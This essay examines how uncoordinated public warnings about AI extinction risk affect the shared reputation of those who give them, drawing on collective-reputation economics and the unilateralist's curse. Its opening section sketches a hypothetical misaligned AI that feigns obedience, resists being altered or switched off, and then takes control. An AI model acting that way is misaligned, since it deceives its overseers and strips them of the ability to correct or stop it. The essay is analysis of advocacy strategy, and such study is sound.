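# Uncoordinated public warnings about AI extinction and the reputation shared by those who give them

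## Who speaks for the people worried about AI extinction?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans, usually because it escapes human control. Since the early 2000s, a growing number of people have warned about it in public, including philosophers, computer scientists, celebrities and, lately, employees of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have no common organisation or agreed spokesman, but outsiders often treat them as one group, so one person's op-ed or resignation post may change how willing outsiders are to listen to the rest.

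### The argument in brief

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. Developers train modern AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what goals the training has produced. Suppose a company builds a very capable system whose goals differ somewhat from the ones its operators intended. Whatever its goals, the system can pursue them better with more money, computers and influence, and worse if people alter it or switch it off. It therefore has reason, the argument goes, to look obedient until nobody can stop it, and then to take control. Humans would die because they are in the way, or because the system uses the resources they live on for something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes an especially stark version of this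 argument. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

### Who makes up the field

"The field" means the researchers, campaigners, policy staff and funders who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, whether or not they agree with one another. In 2025 only about a thousand people worked full time at organisations devoted to the subject, not counting the many academics and company employees who do similar work under another name.

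The oldest group of people worried about AI extinction goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with MIRI, and to LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of his blog. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Yudkowsky began in the 1990s as an enthusiast who wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible, then spent years failing to find a design he thought was safe. A second, wealthier group grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $530 million into the cause since 2016, most of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

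The two strands agree that powerful AI may come soon and end badly, but they argue about much else. Justen, whose employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, writes of "open wounds" between them. They often argue about Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 by senior staff who left OpenAI because they did not trust it on safety. People around Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as hypocritical for speeding up the technology it warns about, while people around the foundation tend to see it as the only careful company among the leading AI developers, able to do the necessary research and raise the alarm.

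After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, university scientists gave the field much of its public credibility, especially Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's models. Nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the Future of Life Institute organise open letters and statements. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI hold protests, which have been small so far. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a march on Anthropic's office in March 2026.

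Many of the warnings come from staff at the AI labs, who also build the technology. Worry about safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Daniel Filan, a researcher, compared this to people deeply concerned about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. He was one of 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Five of the 17 thought it was probably bad that the three companies exist.

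Those interviews are a loose and unrepresentative sample, and nobody from MIRI was available to take part, but they still show how little the field agrees on. Seven of the experts accepted the takeover story to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Some worried more about slower routes to disaster, such as extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence.

Many people who worry about AI don't belong to the field concerned with extinction. Researchers on ethics and bias, Timnit Gebru prominent among them, have objected since 2023 that speculation about extinction takes attention from the harm AI does now. That September, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described "battles among deeply divided factions" beneath nearly all the public declarations, a division that would have been hard to guess from the headlines alone.

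### What they ask for

Some people in the field ask nothing of the public. Many of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* put their hopes in technical work, such as interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) or tests for dangerous behaviour. Others wanted regulation, including independent audits and safety criteria that a company must meet before releasing a system.

More than 1,200 AI lab employees signed a joint statement in July 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow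 down. Their reason for wanting the tools was that competition makes companies and countries unwilling to slow down alone.

Calls for a halt differ mainly in length and scope. In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. PauseAI (2024) wants a worldwide pause on systems above about the same level until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and "strong public buy-in" (reprinted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

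The longer proposals differ widely in the limits they would set. PauseAI and MIRI both measure training in floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic that training a model requires. PauseAI sets its limit at 10^25 operations. MIRI would prohibit any training run above 10^24 under an agreement between the United States and China. Signatories would also have to move any cluster of AI chips worth more than about $500,000 into monitored facilities, and the treaty would permit targeted military action, as a last resort, against anyone still trying to build superintelligence. Stop AI wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model and ban new ones permanently. It would start from PauseAI's limit and lower it to 10^12, a trillionth of MIRI's. It would also outlaw all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and would admit to its proposed federal agency only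 people who believe that general-purpose AI is impossible to control.

Some people in the field think a pause in AI development would do harm. Nora Belrose, one of three experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* who opposed campaigning for a pause, argued that it would leave safety researchers with only weak models to test their ideas on and push development to places with looser rules. She also thought progress might jump more suddenly once the pause ended. So an advocate who demands a shutdown on behalf of everyone worried about AI is demanding something that some of them believe is dangerous.

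### No one authorises a spokesman

The people worried about AI extinction have no procedure for electing a leader, as a political party does, or for voting on a position and disowning a member who misstates it, as a medical association can. Anyone with a following, a famous name or a former job at an AI lab can publish a warning, and reporters and politicians, who need somebody to quote, will usually quote whoever is most visible.

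In March 2023, within days of the pause letter, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that a six-month pause was not enough and that developers should shut everything down. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) was an attempt to tell the camps in the debate apart, but it opened with Elon Musk's signature on the letter and Yudkowsky's line about destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

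Senator Bernie Sanders did something similar in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, posted on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The next day, Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" were admitting that it might endanger humanity's future, as *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported. Sanders had grounds for referring to more than one person. Besides the July statement, there was a public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI do what people intend), saying that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). However, Sanders was promoting a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he had announced before Coxon resigned (Axios,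 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The July signatories had agreed that there was a danger, but they had not agreed to that remedy.

A warning or demand, whether mild or harsh, is uncoordinated advocacy when someone issues it without the agreement of the others whose reputation it affects. Coordination is a matter of degree, since even a letter with thousands of signatures may surprise people who never saw a draft. Outsiders often cannot tell who consulted whom.

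Such a warning may bring a mobilisation gain, meaning attention, supporters, money or political action for the cause. It may also bring a credibility loss, meaning an audience becomes less willing to believe or work with those who warn about AI. The same act can bring the gain to some people and the loss to others. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore, knew nothing about AI by his own account until he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article. He became a campaigner, and CAIS hired him as its director of public engagement. A little over two weeks later, Transformer reports, CAIS parted with him after clips surfaced in which he said that burning down the labs was the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the language. Yudkowsky is not responsible for Sherman's words, and one recruit is not enough to measure the article's effect. Still, the article gained the cause a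 full-time advocate, and CAIS had to explain itself when he misspoke. CAIS could not take away his audience, and he now runs his own campaigning nonprofit.

This kind of harm spreads only to the extent that people in the field share a reputation, meaning that an audience's trust in one member depends partly on what the others say and do. When anyone can act alone, people may act too often, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

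### Whose trust is at stake

Credibility depends on the audience. The general public mostly does not think about the field. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people making videos about AI risk, said the public usually responds, "Who are you guys?" An unknown group's first difficulty is getting noticed, and a loud warning may do little harm to its reputation among people who had no opinion of it.

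Lawmakers differ from voters because many have already encountered the field and formed a view of it. A former Biden official, quoted in Politico and then by Transformer, said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Unlike a voter answering a poll, a senator's office also has to consider how a witness will look to colleagues and donors.

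AI researchers judge the technical claims, and others ask them whether a warning is sound. Even among the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, all of whom took extinction risk at least somewhat seriously, nine thought the AI safety field relied too much on abstract theoretical argument, and four thought some voices were too extreme or too weird. David Krueger, an academic, thought instead that people were too timid about phrases like "AI might take over", since such language gets attention and states the worry clearly.

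Lab staff know the most about the newest systems and can refuse work, press their managers or resign. A warning that calls their employers reckless might make them defensive, but it might equally embolden those who already agree, as Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggests. When lab staff give warnings themselves, sceptics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. As Huamani noted, Coxon felt obliged to say that his fears were no "marketing stunt".

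A warning that wins over one of these audiences can put off another, and the field disagrees about which audience matters most. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that the field's best assets are its standing as a body of experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks this misreads politics, because Congress will deal with AI one way or another and whichever constituencies have organised will shape the result. On McCoy's view, a warning that brings in voters is worth giving even if it puts off professors, whereas Leicht's view is that it would damage the field's expert standing, the only thing lawmakers wanted from it.

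### The episodes

The main public warnings, in order of date, are these:

- From 2001: Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*, a technical plan for benevolent AI, and in the following years becomes steadily more alarmed.
- 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reaches the New York Times bestseller list.
- 2014 and 2015: Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other celebrities warn about AI.
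- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute calls for a pause of at least six months.
- March 2023: Yudkowsky calls in TIME for a complete shutdown.
- May 2023: CAIS publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- July 2026: employees of the frontier labs publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
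- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic.

Some of these were one person's decision, while others were signed by people from several parts of the field before publication, so we can roughly compare the two kinds. Judging any of them also means estimating what would have happened without it, or if someone had handled it differently. ChatGPT's success, for example, would have made AI a political subject in 2023 with or without a letter. Allowing for that, what did each episode achieve, what harm did it do, and to whom?

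## Do people who warn about AI really share one reputation?

Economists and management scholars have worked out when audiences judge the members of a group together. Their theories are mostly about officials and companies, and they have measured the effect in the chemical industry.

### Why outsiders judge a member by the group

The economist Jean Tirole gave the standard account in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993). He argued that a group's reputation reflects how its members have behaved on average. Outsiders see any one member's past conduct imperfectly, so they use the group's record to help predict what that member will do. A newcomer's prospects, and therefore his behaviour, thus depend on what older members did before he arrived.

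Much depends on listeners knowing each person's record only imperfectly. A Senate aide who knew the full record of everyone who asked to see her about AI would have no use for the group's record. But if she could learn nothing about individuals, she could not credit any member for behaving well, so none would gain by it.

Tirole's model is about trust between strangers. An employer can offer someone a valuable job, in which cheating would hurt her badly, or a lesser job, in which it would hurt her less. Some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest, the opportunists, cheat if it pays. The employer may have heard that this person cheated before, but a clean record might only mean that nobody noticed. Let p be the chance that someone with a clean record will act honestly. The valuable job brings her H if he is honest and D if he cheats, and the lesser job brings her h or d.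 She offers the valuable job when

p(H − h) > (1 − p)(d − D),

that is, when the expected gain from trusting an honest person exceeds the expected loss from trusting a cheat.

As an invented example, suppose the loss is three times the gain, so that she needs p to be above 75%. Of every 100 people, 40 are honest, 20 are cheats and 40 are opportunists, and a cheat has a 55% chance of showing a clean record. If the opportunists behave, then 80 well-behaved people and 11 undetected cheats have clean records, p is about 88%, and she trusts them. If the opportunists cheat, only 40 of the 73 people with clean records are honest, p is about 55%, and she trusts nobody. Both situations can last, because opportunists have a reason to keep their records clean only when clean records win trust, and even then only if the gain from cheating isn't too large.

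One bad episode can turn a trusted group into a distrusted one. Tirole imagined a single period in which cheating was so profitable that all the opportunists did it, and afterwards, with their records spoiled, they kept cheating. Employers could not tell how long anyone had been in the group, so they also suspected newcomers who had done nothing wrong. If the suspicion lasted long enough, the newcomers gained nothing from honesty and cheated as well. In the published version, Tirole (1996) wrote that newcomers can suffer for "an original sin of their elders" long after those elders have left, though he also derived conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

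The model fits advocates only in part. Tirole's opportunists cheat for gain, whereas someone who demands that AI companies shut down usually believes in the demand. The model also assumes that outsiders cannot tell newcomers from veterans. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had published research for decades before they began warning about AI, and any reporter can look up that work. The model applies much better to a junior policy researcher asking for a first meeting in Congress, because she has no such record.

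### From people to companies

King, Lenox and Barnett extended the idea to companies in a 2002 book chapter. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King summarise the argument that firms share a "reputation commons" when one firm's acts change how observers judge another firm or the whole industry. If observers can judge each firm separately, there is no commons. The name refers to the village pasture, which herders overgraze because each keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but shares the harm with everyone else.

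Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give several reasons why observers lump firms together. Firms in one industry use similar methods, so a failure at one suggests that the others may be prone to it. Telling them apart takes knowledge and time that outsiders often lack. People also give too much weight to a group's most memorable members when they judge it. All of this could easily apply to people who warn about AI. They share an argument that few outsiders can assess, and a line about airstrikes is easier to remember than a proposal for independent audits.

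Firms can also suffer together even when people can tell them apart. Barnett and King point out that a regulator may apply one rule to a whole industry because that is easier to administer. Likewise, a senator's office might know how PauseAI differs from CAIS and still avoid the whole subject.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

Barnett and King tested for spillovers among US chemical firms. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The industry's trade association responded in late 1989 by introducing the first parts of Responsible Care, a programme under which member firms met local officials, gave plant tours and explained their risks.

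The two researchers searched newspapers and newswires for accidents between 1980 and 2000 and found 92 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. Their sample contained 735 firms with chemical operations, and after each accident they looked at the share prices of the firms that were not to blame. They estimated from earlier trading how each share normally moved with the market, then added up its departures from that pattern over the five days after the accident. An unusual fall meant that investors expected another firm's accident to cost this firm money.

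Before Bhopal, an average accident took about 0.3% off the share price of other firms in the same line of business. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it took off about 1.1%, and after the programme began the loss was negligible. The firms that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period, so in the late 1980s a competitor could expect to lose roughly as much as the firm that had the accident usually did.

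Responsible Care seems to have worked by reducing the harm that an accident at a member firm did to the rest of the industry. Members got no more protection than non-members from accidents elsewhere.

The rise after Bhopal is less certain than it looks, since only about 4% of the observations come from before the disaster. The cause of the later fall is also unclear. Barnett and King followed a single industry and did not compare it with a similar one that had no programme, so something else about the 1990s may have calmed investors. They did check whether memories of Bhopal had simply faded, but the time since the disaster did not explain the change. They did not measure how much the firms told the public, so their explanation that openness reassured people is plausible but untested.

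King's other research found that the programme neither attracted more responsible firms nor led its members to improve. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, he worried that such bodies "may gain undue credence". If people who warn about AI coordinated their messages, they too might become more trusted without becoming more accurate.

### How far one rash statement can pull the rest down

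The damage depends on how an audience combines what it knows about different members. For Tirole, a group's reputation reflects its members' average conduct. In *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, Fauchart and Cowan (2014) studied European chlorine companies trying to repair their reputation after critics called them unsafe. They argue that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, an economics term for a good whose level for everyone is set by the worst contributor.

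Suppose an audience would give five AI groups 8 out of 10 for trustworthiness and a sixth group 2. If the audience judges the field by the average, the field gets 7, and the five can make up for a rash op-ed from the sixth by recruiting more people like Hinton. If the audience judges the field by its least trusted group, the field gets 2, and recruiting doesn't raise the score. The five would then have to restrain the sixth or convince the audience that it does not belong with them.

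### Who pays for a warning

In either case, a shared reputation gives authors poor incentives. Suppose a field has six groups and, for simplicity, that support and trust come in the same units. One group considers a statement that would gain it 10 units of support but lose the field 12 units of trust, 2 from each group. That group would end up 8 ahead, so it publishes. The other five lose 10 in total, leaving the field 2 worse off.

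With the signs reversed, a group could publish evidence that makes everybody's warnings more believable but lose 10 units by doing so, perhaps because the frontier labs would stop cooperating with it. The field would gain 12 units of trust, 2 of which would go to the group. The group would end up 8 units worse off, so it doesn't publish, even though publishing would leave the field as a whole 2 units better off.

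| | Statement that harms the field | Statement that helps the field |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on the author's group | +10 | −10 |
| Its share of the change in trust | −2 | +2 |
| Net result for the author's group | +8 | −8 |
| Net result for the other five together | −10 | +10 |
| Net result for the field | −2 | +2 |

If a statement brings its author's group a gain of b and causes the field a total harm of c, split equally among n groups, the group benefits overall whenever b is greater than c/n, but the field benefits only when b is greater than c. With a total harm of 12 and six groups, a group that would gain between 2 and 12 has an incentive to publish a statement that harms the field overall. A shared reputation therefore leads to too many warnings that help their authors but harm others, and too few that help everyone else but hurt their authors.

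This assumes that authors count only what happens to their own group. Many people in the field care more about preventing a catastrophe than about their employer's standing, and an author who counted all 12 units would stay silent. Such an author might still get the numbers wrong, but through poor judgement rather than bad incentives. Support can also spread. For example, Yudkowsky's TIME article drew in a campaigner who later went to work for CAIS.

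If audiences judged the six groups separately, both problems would disappear, and no group would need a say over another's op-eds. The group with the harmful statement would bear all 12 units of lost trust and end up 2 units behind, so it would have good reason not to publish. The group with the helpful evidence would keep all 12 units gained, end up 2 ahead, and publish.

### Can advocates stand apart from one another?

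Yue and Ingram accept that a firm can escape the problem by distinguishing itself from its industry, but they think few firms can do this. Nike, Gap and Starbucks offered better working conditions than their competitors but still suffered from the backlash against their industries.

Advocates can distinguish themselves from one another more easily than chemical firms can. The public mostly can't see a chemical firm's safety practices until something explodes, so a competitor who says its own plants are safer is asking people to take its word. An advocate's opinions are already public. Someone who opposes bombing data centres can show this by writing that it's a bad idea. The disagreements among advocates are also large. Some would destroy every general-purpose model, while others think even a pause would do harm.

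Disowning a colleague helps less when the audience doubts a belief that both colleagues hold. A reader who finds the proposal for airstrikes absurd may decide that the fear behind it is absurd too. Even if CAIS firmly rejected the proposal, it would still have to defend the claim that AI might kill everyone.

Some people in the field thought in 2023 that they shared a reputation. When members of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the TIME article under the heading *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, Wil Perkins objected to showing it to outsiders because it might "drastically shift someone's opinion on Effective Altruism". A reply pointed out that TIME had 1.6 million print readers and that the article never mentioned effective altruism. That is a good answer for ordinary readers, who can't blame a movement they have never heard of. One advocate's warning probably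 does the most harm to another's reputation among people who know enough to connect the two but not enough to tell them apart, which may include a fair number of reporters and congressional staff.

Effective altruists had reason to be nervous after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its fraud came to light, because its founder was one of the movement's biggest donors. *If EA community-building could be net-negative, what follows?* raises the possibility that the fraud permanently damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. If movements behave like the chemical industry, outsiders would have been most likely to lump people together in the months after the scandal, when the pause letter and the TIME article appeared. However, this is a guess based on share prices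 in one industry.

In an online discussion of how countries might deter one another from building superintelligence, one commenter recalled having worried that Yudkowsky's article would make AI safety as a whole look bad, but thought this now mattered less. Concern about AI had become common and varied, and different people had earned standing with different audiences. PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, could each take their own approach and tell anyone who asked that they disagreed with the others. The commenter thought effective altruists had been wrong to treat reputation as shared, because everyone then felt entitled to veto what everyone else said. Another participant said peer pressure already had a similar effect, with people in AI policy avoiding any mention of military enforcement because their colleagues would think them irresponsible.

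The same commenter made an exception for the foundation Coefficient Giving, through which damage could still pass from one group to another. This exception is bigger than it sounds, because an opponent who can show that one foundation funds two groups can link them even if nobody confuses them.

The rest of the argument is an insider's impression of what outsiders think, and some outsiders do still treat people who warn about AI as one group. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critical essay from outside the field, describes "a growing coalition" against AI development. Its author knew that the members disagreed, and wrote that the only policy most of them shared was to slow AI down somehow. A LessWrong reader objected that most would surely also agree on doing more safety research. The critic still charged all of them with one failed strategy. Senator Sanders was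 friendlier, but he also generalised when he presented Jacob Coxon's resignation posts as an admission by the people building the technology.

### What would settle the question

A survey experiment could measure how far advocates share a reputation. Researchers would show some participants an extreme statement by one advocate and show the others nothing. They would then ask everyone how much they trust that advocate, a second advocate from a different group, and a scientist who has nothing to do with AI. If participants who saw the statement trusted the first advocate 10 points less than the others did, and the second 5 points less, the second advocate would have lost half as much trust as the first. If only the first lost trust, participants would be judging the two advocates separately. If the scientist lost trust as well, the statement would have lowered trust in experts in general.

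Another group of participants could read the same statement along with the second advocate's public disagreement, which would test whether disowning the statement protects that advocate's reputation. The researchers would also need to ask participants how likely they think extinction is. Otherwise they might mistake doubts about the argument for distrust of the person.

Few senators' aides will take part in an experiment, but their appointment diaries would be nearly as useful. Researchers could check whether an office that stopped seeing one organisation after an embarrassing statement kept seeing the others, and whether meetings with those others fell more than meetings on unrelated subjects in the same weeks. This would be the closest equivalent to the share prices Barnett and King studied, and researchers could repeat it for donations and invitations to testify.

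A poll showing that people distrust every AI advocate equally would be weak evidence of a shared reputation, since they might dislike the message whoever gave it. Nor would a quiet year in which no advocate's remarks hurt another's reputation show that their reputations are separate, since the harm might appear only after a disaster. Barnett and King estimate that chemical firms did each other little harm until Bhopal.

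## Are lone advocates likely to speak out too often?

Even an author who puts the whole field ahead of her own group may misjudge whether a statement will help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that such honest mistakes are enough to produce the unilateralist's curse.

When several people are each deciding whether to publish the same warning, any one of them can publish it, even if the others keep quiet because they think it would do harm. Publication therefore depends on the person with the most favourable estimate of the warning's value, and the most favourable of several estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates what something is worth tends to win it and pay too much.

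One of the paper's examples is a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy let a small elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Their decision alone was enough to make the mechanism public, although all four governments had decided against disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that the magazine was wrong, and think it may be too soon to say.

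### A worked example

Suppose going public does more harm than good, with a true value of −1, but nobody knows this. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each person goes public if her own estimate is above zero.

A single person makes that mistake about 16% of the time, because her error has to exceed +1. If N people judge independently, the warning stays unpublished only if all N avoid the mistake. The chance that somebody publishes is therefore

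1 − 0.841^N,

which is about 58% for five people and 82% for ten. Nobody has become more reckless as the group has grown, and each of the ten is still right 84% of the time. More generally, if V is the true value and F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that somebody publishes is 1 − F(−V)^N.

The problem is worst for mildly bad warnings. The chance that at least one of five people would publish a warning worth −0.5 is about 84%, but for one worth −3 it is less than 1%, because people rarely misjudge a warning's value by that much.

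The remedy is for each person to wait for an estimate that is more than just positive. To bring the risk back to 16%, each of five people must wait for an estimate above about +0.83, and each of ten must wait for about +1.12. If the warning were really worth +1, at least one of the five would still clear the higher bar more than 98% of the time. However, each person has to guess how many others could give the same warning. Someone who waits for +0.83 but is in fact the only one would publish a warning worth +1 just 57% of the time, compared with 84% if they had acted on any positive estimate.

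People don't seem to make this kind of adjustment unprompted. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers bid for something without knowing its value. In the version where buyers tend to overpay, the average bid was 3.78, while correct reasoning about what winning implied would have led to bids of about 3.00. In the version where careless reasoning makes bids too low, buyers offered 0.74 when they should have offered about 1.00. These buyers had a price to pay and saw a clear result, whereas an advocate seldom finds out how much her op-ed was worth.

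### When people make the same mistakes

The figures above assume that everyone errs independently, but people who worry about AI read the same forums and talk to the same colleagues. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that somebody publishes the harmful warning falls to about 41% for five people and 54% for ten. If they all make the same error, the chance stays at 16% however many people there are.

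Shared mistakes also make second opinions less valuable. Five people with independent errors who averaged their estimates would wrongly approve the warning about 1% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would wrongly approve it about 10% of the time, and if they all made the same errors, averaging would not help.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, distinguishes the curse from a bias that everybody shares. If everyone overrates warnings, even an author with no colleagues will publish too many. If everyone underrates them, the curse may partly offset that bias. If all five people in the example underrate the harmful warning by 1, the chance that at least one of them publishes it drops to 11%, which is lower than the chance for one unbiased person.

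So it matters whether the field is already too timid. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued that it is in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He recalled a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest thing anyone said was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years, was a greater worry. This is one anecdote, and Soares had a reason to tell it, but it describes people who stayed quiet because they misjudged their listener.

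### How far advocacy fits

In the model, one person's act brings about the entire result, as a first disclosure does. Nobody could make the hydrogen bomb secret again after *The Progressive* had printed it, and an employee who reveals a lab's confidential test results can't take them back either. Most warnings about AI extinction disclose nothing, because the argument has been public since the early 2000s. If one advocate publishes a foolish op-ed, others can answer it, its author can correct it, or readers can forget it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse is milder when people can undo an action, but point out that undoing it uses up resources and that people who disagree may end up in a wasteful tug-of-war. An op-ed can also do damage before anyone replies, for instance if a senator's aide reads it and never sees the rebuttal.

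In the model, an initiative also has the same value whoever undertakes it. This fits a secret formula, which is equally dangerous from any source, but not a warning, whose effect depends heavily on who gives it. Many people could have written that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives, but few could have written it on the day they left Anthropic. When only one person can give a particular warning, N is 1 and there is no curse, although that person can still be wrong.

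Another difficulty is that many disputes in the field aren't about noisy estimates of a single quantity. Two campaigners might agree that an op-ed would recruit a thousand supporters and lose twenty meetings in Congress, but disagree about whether that was a good trade. If they care about different things, there is no single true value for either to overestimate. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know one another's conclusions can't go on disagreeing, but Bostrom and colleagues concede that people in real disputes may well start from different assumptions.

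Disagreement about the size of the risk is at least a disagreement about facts. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely will risk the field's reputation for a small chance of preventing it, while someone who puts it at 5% and trusts in technical work will not. But the first person relies on the same view of the risk each time, rather than making a new random error with each warning. She will therefore be the most willing to speak out every time, and her warnings may nearly all turn out to be justified or nearly all mistaken.

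The last assumption is that everybody wants only the common good, but advocates can also gain fame, donations or sales from a warning. In his essay in favour of speaking plainly, Soares also asked readers to pre-order the book he had written with Yudkowsky, and explained that early orders could get it onto the best-seller lists. He clearly believes the argument, and a best-seller would spread it, but his interest in the book's sales makes it hard for him or anyone else to tell whether his estimate of the value of speaking plainly is unbiased. An author biased by such an interest would err towards publishing, and would publish too much even if nobody else could publish.

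Self-interest usually discourages lab staff from speaking out, since they may lose a well-paid job if they warn the public. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) argues that many people who joined the labs to make AI safer would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what humans can) to the present race, and that they should say so publicly. If it is right about what they prefer, many people at the labs speak out too rarely.

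### Has acting alone mostly done good?

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in situations like these should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They also raised the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. In the 2013 version, they admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Presumably most others with access to the papers thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

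Their best answer is that he should have imagined a larger vote, because the public also had an interest in the war and might well have wanted the papers released. Likewise, with AI, a vote among professional advocates leaves out everyone else the technology might kill, and they might want a blunter warning than the professionals do. But a larger vote would include outsiders who may know nothing about how Congress will react to a message.

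Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. If past scholars were far too deferential, the curse may have helped by counteracting this. Correcting only one of two opposite biases can make things worse. In the 2013 version, they compare this to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes that concession much further. It argues that people already face strong pressure not to act alone, including loyalty to friends, fear of losing funding or promotion, and the difficulty of thinking of anything better, and that a general rule of conformity would discourage them further. The essay's heroes include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a missile alarm was false.

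The essay's list of people who did good by acting alone is an odd one for its purpose. Tubman and Schindler defied slaveholders and Nazis, who did not share their goals and were not just making an honest mistake. A reader replying to the essay raised the same objection to Galileo and Ellsberg. Petrov is famous for not passing on a warning. Semmelweis fits best, because the doctors he told to wash their hands presumably also wanted their patients to live. One could also list lone actors who did harm, such as Thomas Austin, the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but neither list would show how often acting alone turns out well.

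The essay is more persuasive in arguing that critics should name the specific harm they expect instead of citing a general rule. An author can check and answer the claim "This op-ed will embarrass the two senators about to sponsor our bill", but not "You are being unilateral". But some harms are hard to foresee, and the model's advice to be careful applies to precisely those authors who can't think of any. The same reader also thought the curse was a greater danger among effective altruists than elsewhere, because they joined the movement with similar ideas of the good and so come closer to the model's assumption.

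In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the mathematics but argued that society often already manages the problem. He wrote that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. Most entrepreneurs fail, but the economy depends on them trying. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three.

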